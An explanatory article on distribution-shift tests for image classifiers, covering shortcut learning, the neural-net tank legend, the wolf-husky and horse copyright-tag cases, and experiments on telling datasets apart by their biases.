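# Distribution shifts as a test of image classifiers, and the limits of explaining failures by dataset bias

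## What a distribution-shift test is and what it is meant to show

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label, such as "cow" or "teapot", from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train a network on a large collection of labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. They never specify what a cow looks like, so even if the classifier is very accurate, they have no description of what in the images its answers depend on.

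Distribution-shift tests are a popular way to try to find out what an image classifier has learned. Researchers change the images a trained classifier has to label (other photographs, the same animals on other backgrounds, X-rays from another hospital) and count its errors. They often treat these errors as evidence of what the classifier learned and of a fault in its training data. Most of the disagreement is about what can be inferred from the errors.

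### Training, scoring and the held-out sample

The best-known collection is ImageNet, whose makers gathered photographs through web search engines and paid online workers to label them. Its competition version has 1,000 classes. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the once-standard VGG network, lists 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Engineers adjust the network on the training images and score it on the other two sets. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of images labeled correctly. The competition used top-5 error, a more lenient measure that counts an image as an error only if the right label is missing from the network's five best guesses.

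A score on 50,000 images is interesting mainly for what it implies about other images. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out how that step works. The empirical error of a model f is its average error over the n images in the test set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is the average of ℓ over everything the same source could supply. The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test images played no part in making the model, are independent draws from the same population, and are numerous enough. When the test images come from the same source as the training images, that population is the training distribution, meaning all the images that one way of collecting would yield, each with its frequency.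 A good score is then reliable evidence about performance on the training distribution only.

The usual way to meet these conditions is to split one collection at random and hold one part back. But suppose that everyone who contributed a picture of a cow was standing in a meadow. A random split puts meadows behind the cows in both parts, so a network that has learned to recognise meadows scores as well on the held-out part as one that has learned to recognise cows. Collecting more pictures from the same source does not help, because it only makes the same estimate more precise. ImageNet's evaluation sets were made slightly differently, but the result is the same. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that ImageNet's makers formed them by closely following the process that had produced the original dataset. Any habit of the search engines or the labellers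 therefore probably affected both the original dataset and the evaluation sets.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, made the shared regularity easy to see by training a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and label. At least three rules fit the original images, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No test on images of the original kind can distinguish these rules. The pixel-counting rule would fail on a test set with randomised sizes.

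*Shortcuts* (2020), a popular account of the work in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, argues that the network was not wrong to use position, because position and shape were both valid solutions to the problem as posed and nothing in the images favoured shape. When two rules fit equally well, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the preference built into its architecture and training method. People have an inductive bias too, and for stars and moons they favour shape.

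### The kinds of shift test

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is tested on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use, describes both the training and test data as mixtures of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or continents. Each mixture is written P = Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution of data from domain d and q_d is that domain's share. In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from the training data. In a subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training and only the shares change.

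A distribution-shift test deliberately uses images that differ from the training images and compares a classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on ordinary images. The easiest method is to use another dataset that has some of the same classes. However, two datasets differ in many ways at once, so a drop in accuracy does not show which difference mattered.

Taking new photographs gives more control. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had workers pose objects in their own homes, following instructions that randomised the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. Other researchers edit existing images by adding noise or simulated fog, repainting a photograph in another style, or cutting out an animal and pasting it onto a new background. Some edits produce conflict images, in which an incidental feature points to one label and the object to another,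 such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

The type of shift a researcher picks matters. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models of the time under 213 conditions. They called a shift "natural" if it used only unmodified images and "synthetic" if it came from editing images. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts often brought little or no robustness to natural ones.

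"Synthetic" can also refer to images that don't start from a photograph. *PUG* (2023), from Meta's research laboratory, used a video-game engine to render 70 animals on 64 backgrounds in three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations, producing 215,040 images, one for every combination. Controlling images this closely makes them less realistic, though using a game engine reduces the loss.

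The remaining kind of test needs no new images. Researchers divide the test set into groups and either score the groups separately or change their proportions. One dataset in *WILDS* contains satellite images labeled by land use, and Koh and colleagues report that a model's accuracy was 55.3% on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa. Changing the proportions of images from those two regions could produce any overall accuracy between the two figures.

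### Accuracy, mapping, features and computation

Discussions of these tests slide between four things, and a good deal of confusion comes from the sliding.

Accuracy is the share of images in a particular test set that a model labels correctly. It does not determine the model's input-output mapping, which is the label the model would give to every possible image, including those in no test set. Two models with 90% accuracy on the same test set can misclassify entirely different images. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training procedure finds.

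A feature is a property of the image, such as the outline of the horns or the colour of the ground. A mapping depends on a feature if changing that feature alone would change some of the answers. A decision rule is the mapping described by the features it depends on. Reliance is how much the model's correct answers depend on a given feature being there. A stable feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same from one dataset to the next, which is true of a cow's body but not of the meadow.

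A classifier's internal computation is the arithmetic that turns pixels into a label. If an engineer reorders the units in a layer along with their connections, the table of weights looks different but every label stays the same. Networks with different designs may also agree on every image in a test while computing the labels differently.

A story about rats in Geirhos and colleagues shows how much these can differ. One of them heard it from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s. Rats learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by using subtle differences in the colour of the walls. This was surprising, because a rat's retina supports only crude colour vision. The rats turned out to be smelling the paint. Their performance was real, but the experimenters had attributed it to the wrong feature. Geirhos and colleagues see the same mistake in machine learning, where people tacitly assume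 that a system which performs like a human must be using a human strategy.

A distribution-shift test measures a classifier's accuracy. If the researcher keeps the individual answers, they also provide a sample of how the classifier maps images to labels. Any claim about which features the classifier uses is an inference from that sample, and claims about its internal computation require further inference.

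### Shortcuts and the usual inference

Most of the vocabulary for this inference comes from the same 2020 paper, in which Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule, most of them useless. The next contains the rules that fit the training images, and the one inside that contains the rules that also work on new images from the same source. The innermost set contains the intended solution, which also works when the images change in ways a person would consider harmless. A shortcut is a rule that scores well on held-out images from the same source but fails once some incidental regularity is gone.

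That definition concerns where a rule succeeds and where it fails, but researchers use it to draw conclusions about features and then about data. If accuracy falls when feature F changes, they infer that the model was using F, and therefore that the training data were biased. The standard illustration is a network that recognises cows on grass and fails on cows elsewhere, "revealing 'grass' as an unintended (shortcut) predictor", as Geirhos and colleagues put it. Barbu and colleagues reason in the same way about their household objects, on which models did 40–45% worse than on other benchmarks, and attribute the drop to their controls for biases. Later papers tend to treat the link as background knowledge. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) opens by calling shortcut learning "a central cause" of failure under distribution shift, and *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*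 (2026) calls it "a common cause", though both phrasings allow for other causes.

The last step, from the feature to the data, is less secure than it looks. Dataset bias, in the sense worth worrying about, is a regularity that comes from how a dataset was collected and does not hold in the wider world. The association between cows and grass does not obviously qualify, because a fair sample of the world's cows would also show many of them on grass. Geirhos and colleagues say that many opportunities for shortcuts follow from natural relationships of this kind, yet they also refer to them as "so-called dataset biases".

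Researchers also use the word "spurious" inconsistently. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on "spurious" correlations to see what the word meant in each. In statistics it means a correlation that is not causal, and 12 of the papers (4%) used it that way. In 126 papers (44%) a correlation was spurious if it failed to generalise to new data, and in 104 (36%) if it was irrelevant to the task. Some papers gave more than one reason. Under most of these definitions, whether a dataset is faulty depends partly on what the person testing the model wanted from it.

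### Two rules with the same scores

The step from a fall in accuracy to a feature can be checked with arithmetic. Imagine a classifier that separates cows from camels. The usual background is grass for a cow and sand for a camel, and the unusual one is the other way round. The classifier labels every animal correctly on its usual background and 80% of animals correctly on an unusual one. If a share q of the test photographs has usual backgrounds, then

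accuracy = q × 100% + (1 − q) × 80%

The classifier's accuracy is 99% when 95% of the photographs have the usual background, 90% when 50% do, and 81% when 5% do. The classifier is the same in each test, so the 18-point fall comes entirely from the choice of photographs. Most readers of such figures would conclude that the classifier uses the background.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows, usually photographed on grass, from camels, usually photographed on sand. In one photograph out of five, whatever the setting, the animal has its back to the camera and is hard to make out. The *background rule* uses the animal's body when it is clear, and otherwise answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. This rule is always right on the usual backgrounds. When the backgrounds are swapped, it gets every unclear animal wrong, so its accuracy falls to 80%.

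Suppose a *body rule* never uses the background. It correctly classifies animals seen from behind, but it is wrong whenever the animal is small in the frame or badly lit. Pictures of cows in meadows don't have these problems, because cows in meadows are easy to photograph well. Someone who comes across a camel in a meadow has to take whatever picture they can, and one in five of the unusual photographs shows a small or badly lit animal. The body rule therefore also scores 100% on usual backgrounds and 80% on unusual ones, so it has the same accuracy as the background rule on every mixture of the two, including those where the background rule scores 99%, 90% and 81%.

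Checking the errors one by one might reveal the difference between the two rules if the animals seen from behind and the small or dark ones are in different photographs. If the animals seen from behind in the unusual photographs are also the small or dark ones, both rules miss the same pictures and, with only two labels available, give the same wrong answers. The mappings still differ, but only on images that nobody has tested. The word "shortcut" doesn't distinguish the rules either, because both are shortcuts by the 2020 definition.

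Test data often differ in difficulty as well as in the feature of interest, so the body rule is less contrived than it may look. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a fall in performance into the parts caused by more examples of the kind the model already found hard, by a changed relation between features and label, and by examples that training hardly covered. Small, dark animals could count as hard examples or unfamiliar ones, depending on how many the training set contained.

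Koh and colleagues raise the same worry about a task in which models find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, training on images from Europe and testing on images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out, so a model might score badly in a new region even without any shift. To check this, they trained another model on a mixture that included images from the test regions and scored it on those regions alone. It reached 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained without such images, so difficulty alone did not explain the low score. This control would be less useful for the cows and camels. A network trained on some of the unusual photographs would learn from cows on sand and from small, dark animals at the same time, so its improvement would fit either rule.

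Changing only the background of a photograph does distinguish the rules, because the animal's size, lighting and pose stay the same.

| Test photographs | Background rule | Body rule |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background, as taken | 100% | 100% |
| Unusual background, as taken | 80% | 80% |
| Animals from the usual photographs, moved to an unusual background | 80% | 100% |
| Animals from the unusual photographs, moved to their usual background | 100% | 80% |

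The bottom two rows give opposite results, and this contrast is the main argument in *PUG* for rendered images. In ordinary photographs, each object has its own surroundings, so it is never clear whether the context or the object caused a failure. If a model recognises a rendered elephant on a road but fails on the identical elephant in a museum, the change of background caused the failure. Changing the background of a real photograph is a less controlled test, because cutting out an animal can leave a seam and the new background may change how visible the animal is. A dark cow, for example, stands out better against pale sand than against a hedge.

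Even a perfect swap can show only that the background affects the model's answer, not that the model uses grass. In every one of these photographs, the grass was green and the sand was not, so a rule that detects blades of grass and a rule that counts green pixels would produce the same table. To separate them, we would need photographs of cows on a parched yellow field, or of camels in front of a green barn door. If the model labeled those camels as cows, we still wouldn't know whether it was responding to the green hue or to the door being darker than sand.

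## The tank and wolf stories, and a documented case with horses

The best-known example of a neural network learning the wrong thing from its training photographs is a story about tanks. As people usually tell it, the US Army wanted a network that could spot camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers trained one on half of their photographs, and it labelled the other half perfectly, but when the Army took new photographs, it did no better than chance. Eventually someone noticed that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty woods on sunny ones.

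The tank story probably never happened. The essayist Gwern Branwen collected more than twenty versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and traced none of them to a report of the original project. The versions also contradict each other on almost every detail. One man remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. In some versions the sun shines on the tanks, and in others on the empty woods. One network distinguishes morning from afternoon by the angle of the shadows, while another detects a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The task may be to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. The researchers find their mistake within hours, in front of an audience of officers, or when robot tanks start firing wildly on a hazy day.

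In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman tried to trace the story to its source and noticed that it came to be told more as fact. In a 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the neural-network approach to AI). In a book from the same year, Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage nearly word for word but dropped "the legend of". Neither version includes a source.

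### A question after a talk

The tank story most likely began with a remark from the audience at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described it in a 2013 email, which appears in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. About half a century earlier, Fredkin had heard someone in Los Angeles present a network that detected tanks in a picture. He stood up and said it was obvious that the picture with the tanks showed a sunny day and the picture without them a cloudy one. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he did not say in the email that anyone had checked this.

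Branwen thinks the talk may have been about the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a layered network at Philco-Ford in 1962–63 to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. This is a guess, as Fredkin named neither of them. If Branwen is right, Fredkin's suggestion may well have been wrong. A 1962 report by Kanal and others describes a processing step that picks out edges and "eliminates absolute brightness scale", and it is unclear whether a network working from such images could have used overall brightness. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which prevented him and Randall from publishing their results.

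Branwen concludes that the story is "definitely not real as usually told", which is a bit stronger than the evidence allows. A secret project might have failed in this way and left no public trace. Kanal and Randall's network may not have been the only possible source of the story, since a declassified technical report, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, lists "tanks-versus-background" experiments and an adaptive learning program.

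Whichever network it was, Fredkin had pointed out a plausible flaw in the photographs. As people retold the story, this became a finding about what the network had learned, although there is no record of anyone testing it. Someone could easily have tested it by darkening the sunny picture, brightening the cloudy one, and running the network again. If the network was using brightness, its answers should have swapped.

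The researchers in the legend see the network fail on new photographs, look through the old ones, notice the weather and stop there, without testing whether the weather caused the failure. But shadows, clouds or film development would explain the failure equally well, which is presumably why people still tell the story with so many different endings.

### Snow behind the wolves

In a companion story, a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies relied on the snow instead. This classifier did exist, but Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained it badly on purpose. Their paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a classifier's answer. They wanted to know whether these explanations would help people notice that a classifier was bad.

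They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on features from an early layer of one of Google's pretrained networks. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

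The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were a husky on snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with the explanations added and repeated the questions.

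| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group, so some of the change may have come from the students taking a second look at the photographs. It also didn't test whether explanations would have made people distrust a good classifier. The results are evidence about people, so they cannot show how often classifiers learn to use snow when nobody has arranged the photographs to make them do it.

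People who retell the story often leave out that the model's makers had planned its mistake. Branwen quotes a 2017 article that says only that the network "learned incorrectly". Specialists leave it out too. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, mention the wolves and huskies as an example of a model learning an artefact, without adding that this was planned. Their own main example is much better evidence that models learn artefacts.

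### The copyright tag on the horses

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was relying on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see their faces. Machine-learning researchers now use his name for models that get the right answers from unintended cues.

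The model in this case was a Fisher vector classifier, a type that neural networks have since replaced. It describes the edges in small patches of a greyscale image, summarises those descriptions for the whole image and for seven parts of it, and gives each number in the summary a weight. The researchers trained it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes, and compared it with a neural network.

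An overlapping team had first reported the problem four years earlier, in *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015). The paper scored both models by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks photographs containing an object above those without it. Over all 20 classes, the Fisher vector classifier scored 59.99% and the network 72.12%. On horses they scored 80.45% and 81.60%, so anyone looking only at those scores would have thought the two models about equally good at recognising horses.

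To see what the scores depended on, the researchers used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from a model's score for a class, f(x), and works backwards through the calculation, dividing the score among the inputs to each step. Each pixel p ends up with a relevance R_p, and these add up to the score:

f(x) = Σ R_p

The relevances can be displayed as a heatmap of the photograph. For a photograph of a horse, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The researchers went back to the collection and found that about a fifth of the horse photographs had similar tags and came from a single horse-themed website. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

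A heatmap only suggests which feature matters, and heatmap methods themselves need testing, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. Only the tag had changed, so it was responsible, whereas the tank story includes no such test.

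Even so, it is an oversimplification to say that the classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag, because four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group similar heatmaps, and it found four patterns in how the classifier identified horses. Two involved the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The third involved the horse and rider, and the fourth involved hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course. The researchers expected the classifier to fail on horses in the real world, but editing a few photographs does not test that, and the classifier could still use hurdles to identify horses on real show-jumping courses.

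The hurdles also provide a real example of two rules with similar scores. Both models found a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier was using the hurdles. The network was responding to the horses and their riders, which in these pictures happened to be facing the camera in mid-jump. This conclusion is less secure than the one about the tag, because it rests on heatmaps and not on tests with the hurdles edited out of the photographs.

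The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich described a similar accident in his own project to recognise 54 classes of insect, in a post that Branwen quotes. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and the student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly good, but a heatmap showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". His account is first-hand, unlike any version of the tank story, but he gives no accuracy figures and does not mention a test with the bubbles removed.

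### Is dataset bias exaggerated?

Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real but thinks the tank story exaggerates it, and would rather people worried about AI systems that pursue badly chosen goals. The argument is mainly about networks from around 2017, when engineers usually standardised the brightness of their images. They also used data augmentation, which creates extra training images by randomly cropping, flipping, recolouring or darkening the originals. A network trained on bright and dim versions of the same tank image is unlikely to rely on brightness.

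Engineers also tended to start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which already responded to edges and shapes. ImageNet has many classes and its photographs come from many people and places, so a shortcut that works across all of them is hard to find. Branwen expects further training to remove any shortcut that works for only one class. If a network did learn a shortcut, a heatmap would probably reveal it before anyone used the network. If dataset bias were such a common problem, people would have plenty of real failures to cite and would not need "a fiction from 50 years ago".

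These are good reasons to doubt that a modern network would learn average brightness, but they are less convincing for other regularities. Augmentation only deals with the properties that engineers think to vary. Randomly darkening photographs, for example, does not stop a network from relying on a copyright tag.

The horse case gives some support to the argument about pretraining. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network did not rely on the tag partly because it had already learned from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses). The Fisher vector classifier had only the small PASCAL collection to learn from. But the models also differed in other ways. The Fisher vector classifier uses separate numbers to describe different parts of the image, so it can easily give weight to one corner. The network's PASCAL training images also came from the 2012 edition,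 not the 2007 one, and if tags were rarer there, the network had less chance to learn them. A fairer test would train one network design on the same tagged photographs with and without pretraining.

The same network also provides evidence against Branwen. It needed square images, so the researchers had extended each photograph by repeating the pixels along its edges, then cropped and mirrored the result to get ten training images. For aeroplanes, this often added plain blue strips at the top and bottom, and the network learned to treat such strips as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers filled the added areas with random noise instead, the network's aeroplane score fell sharply, but filling them with sky blue lowered it much less. Adding plain sky-coloured strips to photographs without aeroplanes raised the score. The network still relied mostly on the aeroplanes themselves, so this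 was a smaller fault than its reliance on the horse tag. But it arose despite pretraining and augmentation, and the researchers' own preparation of the images had created the pattern. They had missed the fault when looking through heatmaps for all 20 classes, and found it only when their program grouped the heatmaps automatically.

In one of Branwen's own examples, a fish-recognition contest on the website Kaggle, pretraining did not prevent a failure. Pretrained networks seemed to solve the problem almost immediately, then failed on the contest's validation images. It turned out that the boat in a photograph could reveal the type of fish.

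Having many classes does not help much by itself either. Dietterich had 54, but each was photographed separately, so a classifier could tell them all apart by the bubbles. Branwen's reasoning holds only if each class has photographs from many different sources. Even collecting pictures from the web does not guarantee this, as the horse case shows.

Branwen lists other real cases, including skin-cancer photographs with rulers in them, but points out that ordinary held-out data caught most of the problems. This is a fair reply to the claim that such errors usually go unnoticed until a system is in use, but it is weak evidence that they are rare, because a list of known cases includes only those that somebody caught.

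## Telling datasets apart, and testing on another dataset

The copyright tags on the horses were a peculiarity of one class in one benchmark. Whole datasets can also be recognisable, even when their makers try to collect as varied a set of pictures as possible. In 2011, Torralba and Efros described two experiments in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. In one, they trained a program to guess which dataset a picture came from. In the other, they trained object classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. Neither experiment shows that classifiers fail on other datasets because they have learned the features that distinguish their own, and later work suggests that this is true only under certain conditions.

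### Name That Dataset

In their first experiment, Name That Dataset, Torralba and Efros took 1,000 random images from each of 12 datasets that were popular at the time. They trained a linear classifier, which scores an image by adding up weighted features, to identify the dataset each image came from. Its best accuracy on new images was 39%, compared with 8% for guessing, and accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

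Much of this probably came from the datasets' different purposes. Some contained city streets and others countryside, and some contained professional photographs and others snapshots. To reduce these differences, Torralba and Efros cropped pictures from five datasets to show only the cars, then repeated the experiment. The classifier still named the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Among the cars that were easiest to match to their dataset, those from Caltech-101 tended to face sideways, many from ImageNet were racing cars, and those from LabelMe were often partly hidden by small objects.

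### Training on one dataset and testing on another

For the second experiment, Torralba and Efros chose six datasets that all had labelled cars and people. They trained each classifier on 500 pictures with the object and 2,000 without it, all from one dataset. They tested it on each of the six datasets, using 50 pictures with the object and 1,000 without. They scored it by average precision, the ranking measure used in the horse case. A classifier that ranked the test pictures at random would score about 5%.

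For cars, the average score was 53.4% when the training and test pictures came from the same dataset, and 27.5% when they came from different ones. The score of the classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell the most, from 96.9% on its own dataset to an average of 26.7% on the other five.

Some classifiers, however, scored higher on other datasets than on their own. One trained on ImageNet to find pictures of people scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% on the other datasets. The one trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, the benchmark with the tagged horses, scored 20.7% on its own dataset and averaged 27.1% on the others.

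| Test dataset | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| LabelMe | 11.1% | 26.6% |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| ImageNet | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| MSRC | 61.0% | 78.4% |
| Caltech-101 | 76.7% | 99.6% |

Pictures of people are much easier to find in MSRC and Caltech-101 than in the other datasets, and the scores on these two raise the average. On each of the five unfamiliar datasets, the ImageNet classifier did worse than the classifier trained on that dataset. So the shift did lower its scores, but the test sets differed enough in difficulty to hide this.

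Harder test pictures can also make a shift look more harmful than it is. It is fairer to score two models on the same test pictures, as Koh and colleagues did with wheat, and each row of the table gives scores for the same test pictures. Differences in difficulty don't explain the overall fall from 53.4% to 27.5%, because each dataset served as the test set equally often in both averages. They could affect the fall for any single classifier, including the one trained on Caltech-101.

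### Four sources of bias

Torralba and Efros suggested four reasons why the scores fell, including the three below. *Selection bias* comes from how people choose pictures. A keyword search, for example, returns only certain kinds. *Capture bias* comes from photographers' habits, such as putting the object in the middle. When Torralba and Efros searched Google for mugs, nearly all the mugs had their handles on the right. *Label bias* comes from vague categories, so one person labels a picture "grass" and another labels a similar one "lawn".

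The fourth, *negative set bias*, concerns the pictures without the object. A classifier learns to distinguish cars from whatever else its dataset contains, which may be a poor sample of everything that is not a car. To measure this, Torralba and Efros used detectors, which locate the object in a picture. They tested each detector on cars from its own dataset, but took the examples without cars from all six datasets. The SUN09 detector's score fell from 67.6% to 53.8%, and the scores of the LabelMe and PASCAL detectors fell by similar amounts. The cars still came from each detector's own dataset, so the detectors were probably mistaking unfamiliar objects for cars. The ImageNet detector's score rose slightly, which Torralba and Efros attributed to the variety of its training examples.

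These biases can cause failures even in a classifier that ignores everything but the object, as with the body rule for cows and camels. Torralba and Efros point out that if a dataset's only cars are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family saloon from the side.

### The same game with web-scale collections

Over the next decade, researchers built much larger datasets, partly hoping to make them more representative. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, played Name That Dataset with three of them: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), and CC and DataComp (both captioned pictures from the wider web). They trained a modern network on a million images from each. It identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

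People found this much harder. Liu and He recruited 20 researchers with a background in machine learning, let them browse the training images for as long as they liked, and gave each 100 new images to sort. Their average accuracy was 45.4%, and the 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest.

Liu and He then tried to rule out uninteresting explanations, such as the network having memorised its training images. They drew three random samples from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart as if they were different datasets. It could memorise the samples if they were small enough, but on new images it did no better than guessing. By contrast, the networks trained to tell the real datasets apart became more accurate on new images when given more training images.

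The network might also have used faint technical marks, such as those left by JPEG compression, which discards detail to make image files smaller. Liu and He damaged all the images, trained new networks on them, and found that accuracy usually fell only a little. It was 80.2% after strong random colour changes, 78.1% after strong blurring, 75.1% after adding heavy noise and 78.4% after shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels.

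Liu and He also tested whether a network trained to name datasets had learned anything useful for recognising objects. They froze the network and trained only a new final layer to label ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This gave 27.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights. They concluded that the datasets differed partly in content, though they acknowledged that the exact form of the bias was "largely unclear". The 27.7% is weak evidence for this conclusion, because any network that had learned to detect edges and textures would probably beat random weights, and a good general-purpose network reached 76.7% in the same test.

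In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) examined more directly what form the bias takes. They changed all the images from the three datasets so that only one kind of information remained, then trained a new network to identify which dataset each image came from. They trained for less time than the earlier study, so accuracy on unchanged images was lower, at 82.0%.

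| What was left of each image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| A reconstruction from a compressed code | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distances from the camera | 73.1% |
| A map of the kinds of object in the picture | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |

The best evidence that the datasets differ in content is that a program could tell them apart using only captions, which a vision-language model had written from the pictures. Zeng and colleagues found, for example, that YFCC had more outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp had more digital graphics. But the datasets also differed in ways that have little to do with content, such as average brightness, which was lower in YFCC's pictures.

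These percentages overlap, so they cannot be added up or treated as shares of the 82.0%. For example, a network might identify the source of a beach photograph from its caption, its outlines or its colours. Each figure measures how well a network can identify the source from one kind of information, but a network trained on the unchanged images might not use that information at all.

### Traces of the original size

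Liu and He's main network had 27 million adjustable numbers, but one with only 7,000 still reached 72.4%, far above the human average. This was hard to reconcile with the idea that the networks recognised content. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suspected that such a small network was using a much simpler clue, possibly the pictures' original size.

Their argument starts from a difference in picture size between the collections. Most pictures about 100 pixels across came from DataComp, while CC was the most common source of pictures about 640 pixels across. Before training, researchers resize every picture to the same dimensions, here 224 by 224 pixels. This hides the original size but leaves traces of the resizing. Enlarging a small picture adds blended pixels that make it smooth, while shrinking a large one packs its detail closer together.

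Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs on the same three datasets, and all reached 84–87% accuracy. The networks confused the same datasets with each other, and most of their mistakes involved pictures of sizes that were common in more than one dataset. This fits the size explanation but doesn't prove it, so they ran three further tests.

In the first, they gave the trained networks computer-generated patterns with no objects or scenes. Of 1,000 patterns made at 100 by 100 pixels, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 made at 640 by 640, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. An even split would have given each dataset about 333. The networks were therefore responding to size, or to something that changed with it, when the images had no content. They might rely on it less with real photographs.

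Next, they shrank all the photographs to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them to the usual 224, to make the traces of the original size fainter. New networks trained on these photographs were between 68% and 72% accurate, a fall from the earlier result. However, the shrinking did not remove the traces completely, and it also removed fine detail that might have helped the networks recognise content. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the fall came from the fainter traces, or what the networks used to get about 70% of the answers right.

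In the third test, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it again and subtracted the result from the original, leaving only what the resizing had changed. Networks trained on these residual images reached 88–89% accuracy, higher than those trained on the photographs themselves. They see this as evidence that the traces alone are enough to identify a dataset. But subtracting a blurred copy leaves the outlines of whatever is in the photograph, so the residual images still had some content.

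Together, the tests strongly suggest that size traces contribute to the high scores. Saleknia and Sabokrou also argue that Liu and He's experiments with damaged images did not rule this out, because noise and colour changes can destroy compression marks without destroying the traces of resizing. This objection is reasonable for most of those controls, but less convincing for the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, where accuracy was still 78.4% even though most of the fine detail was gone.

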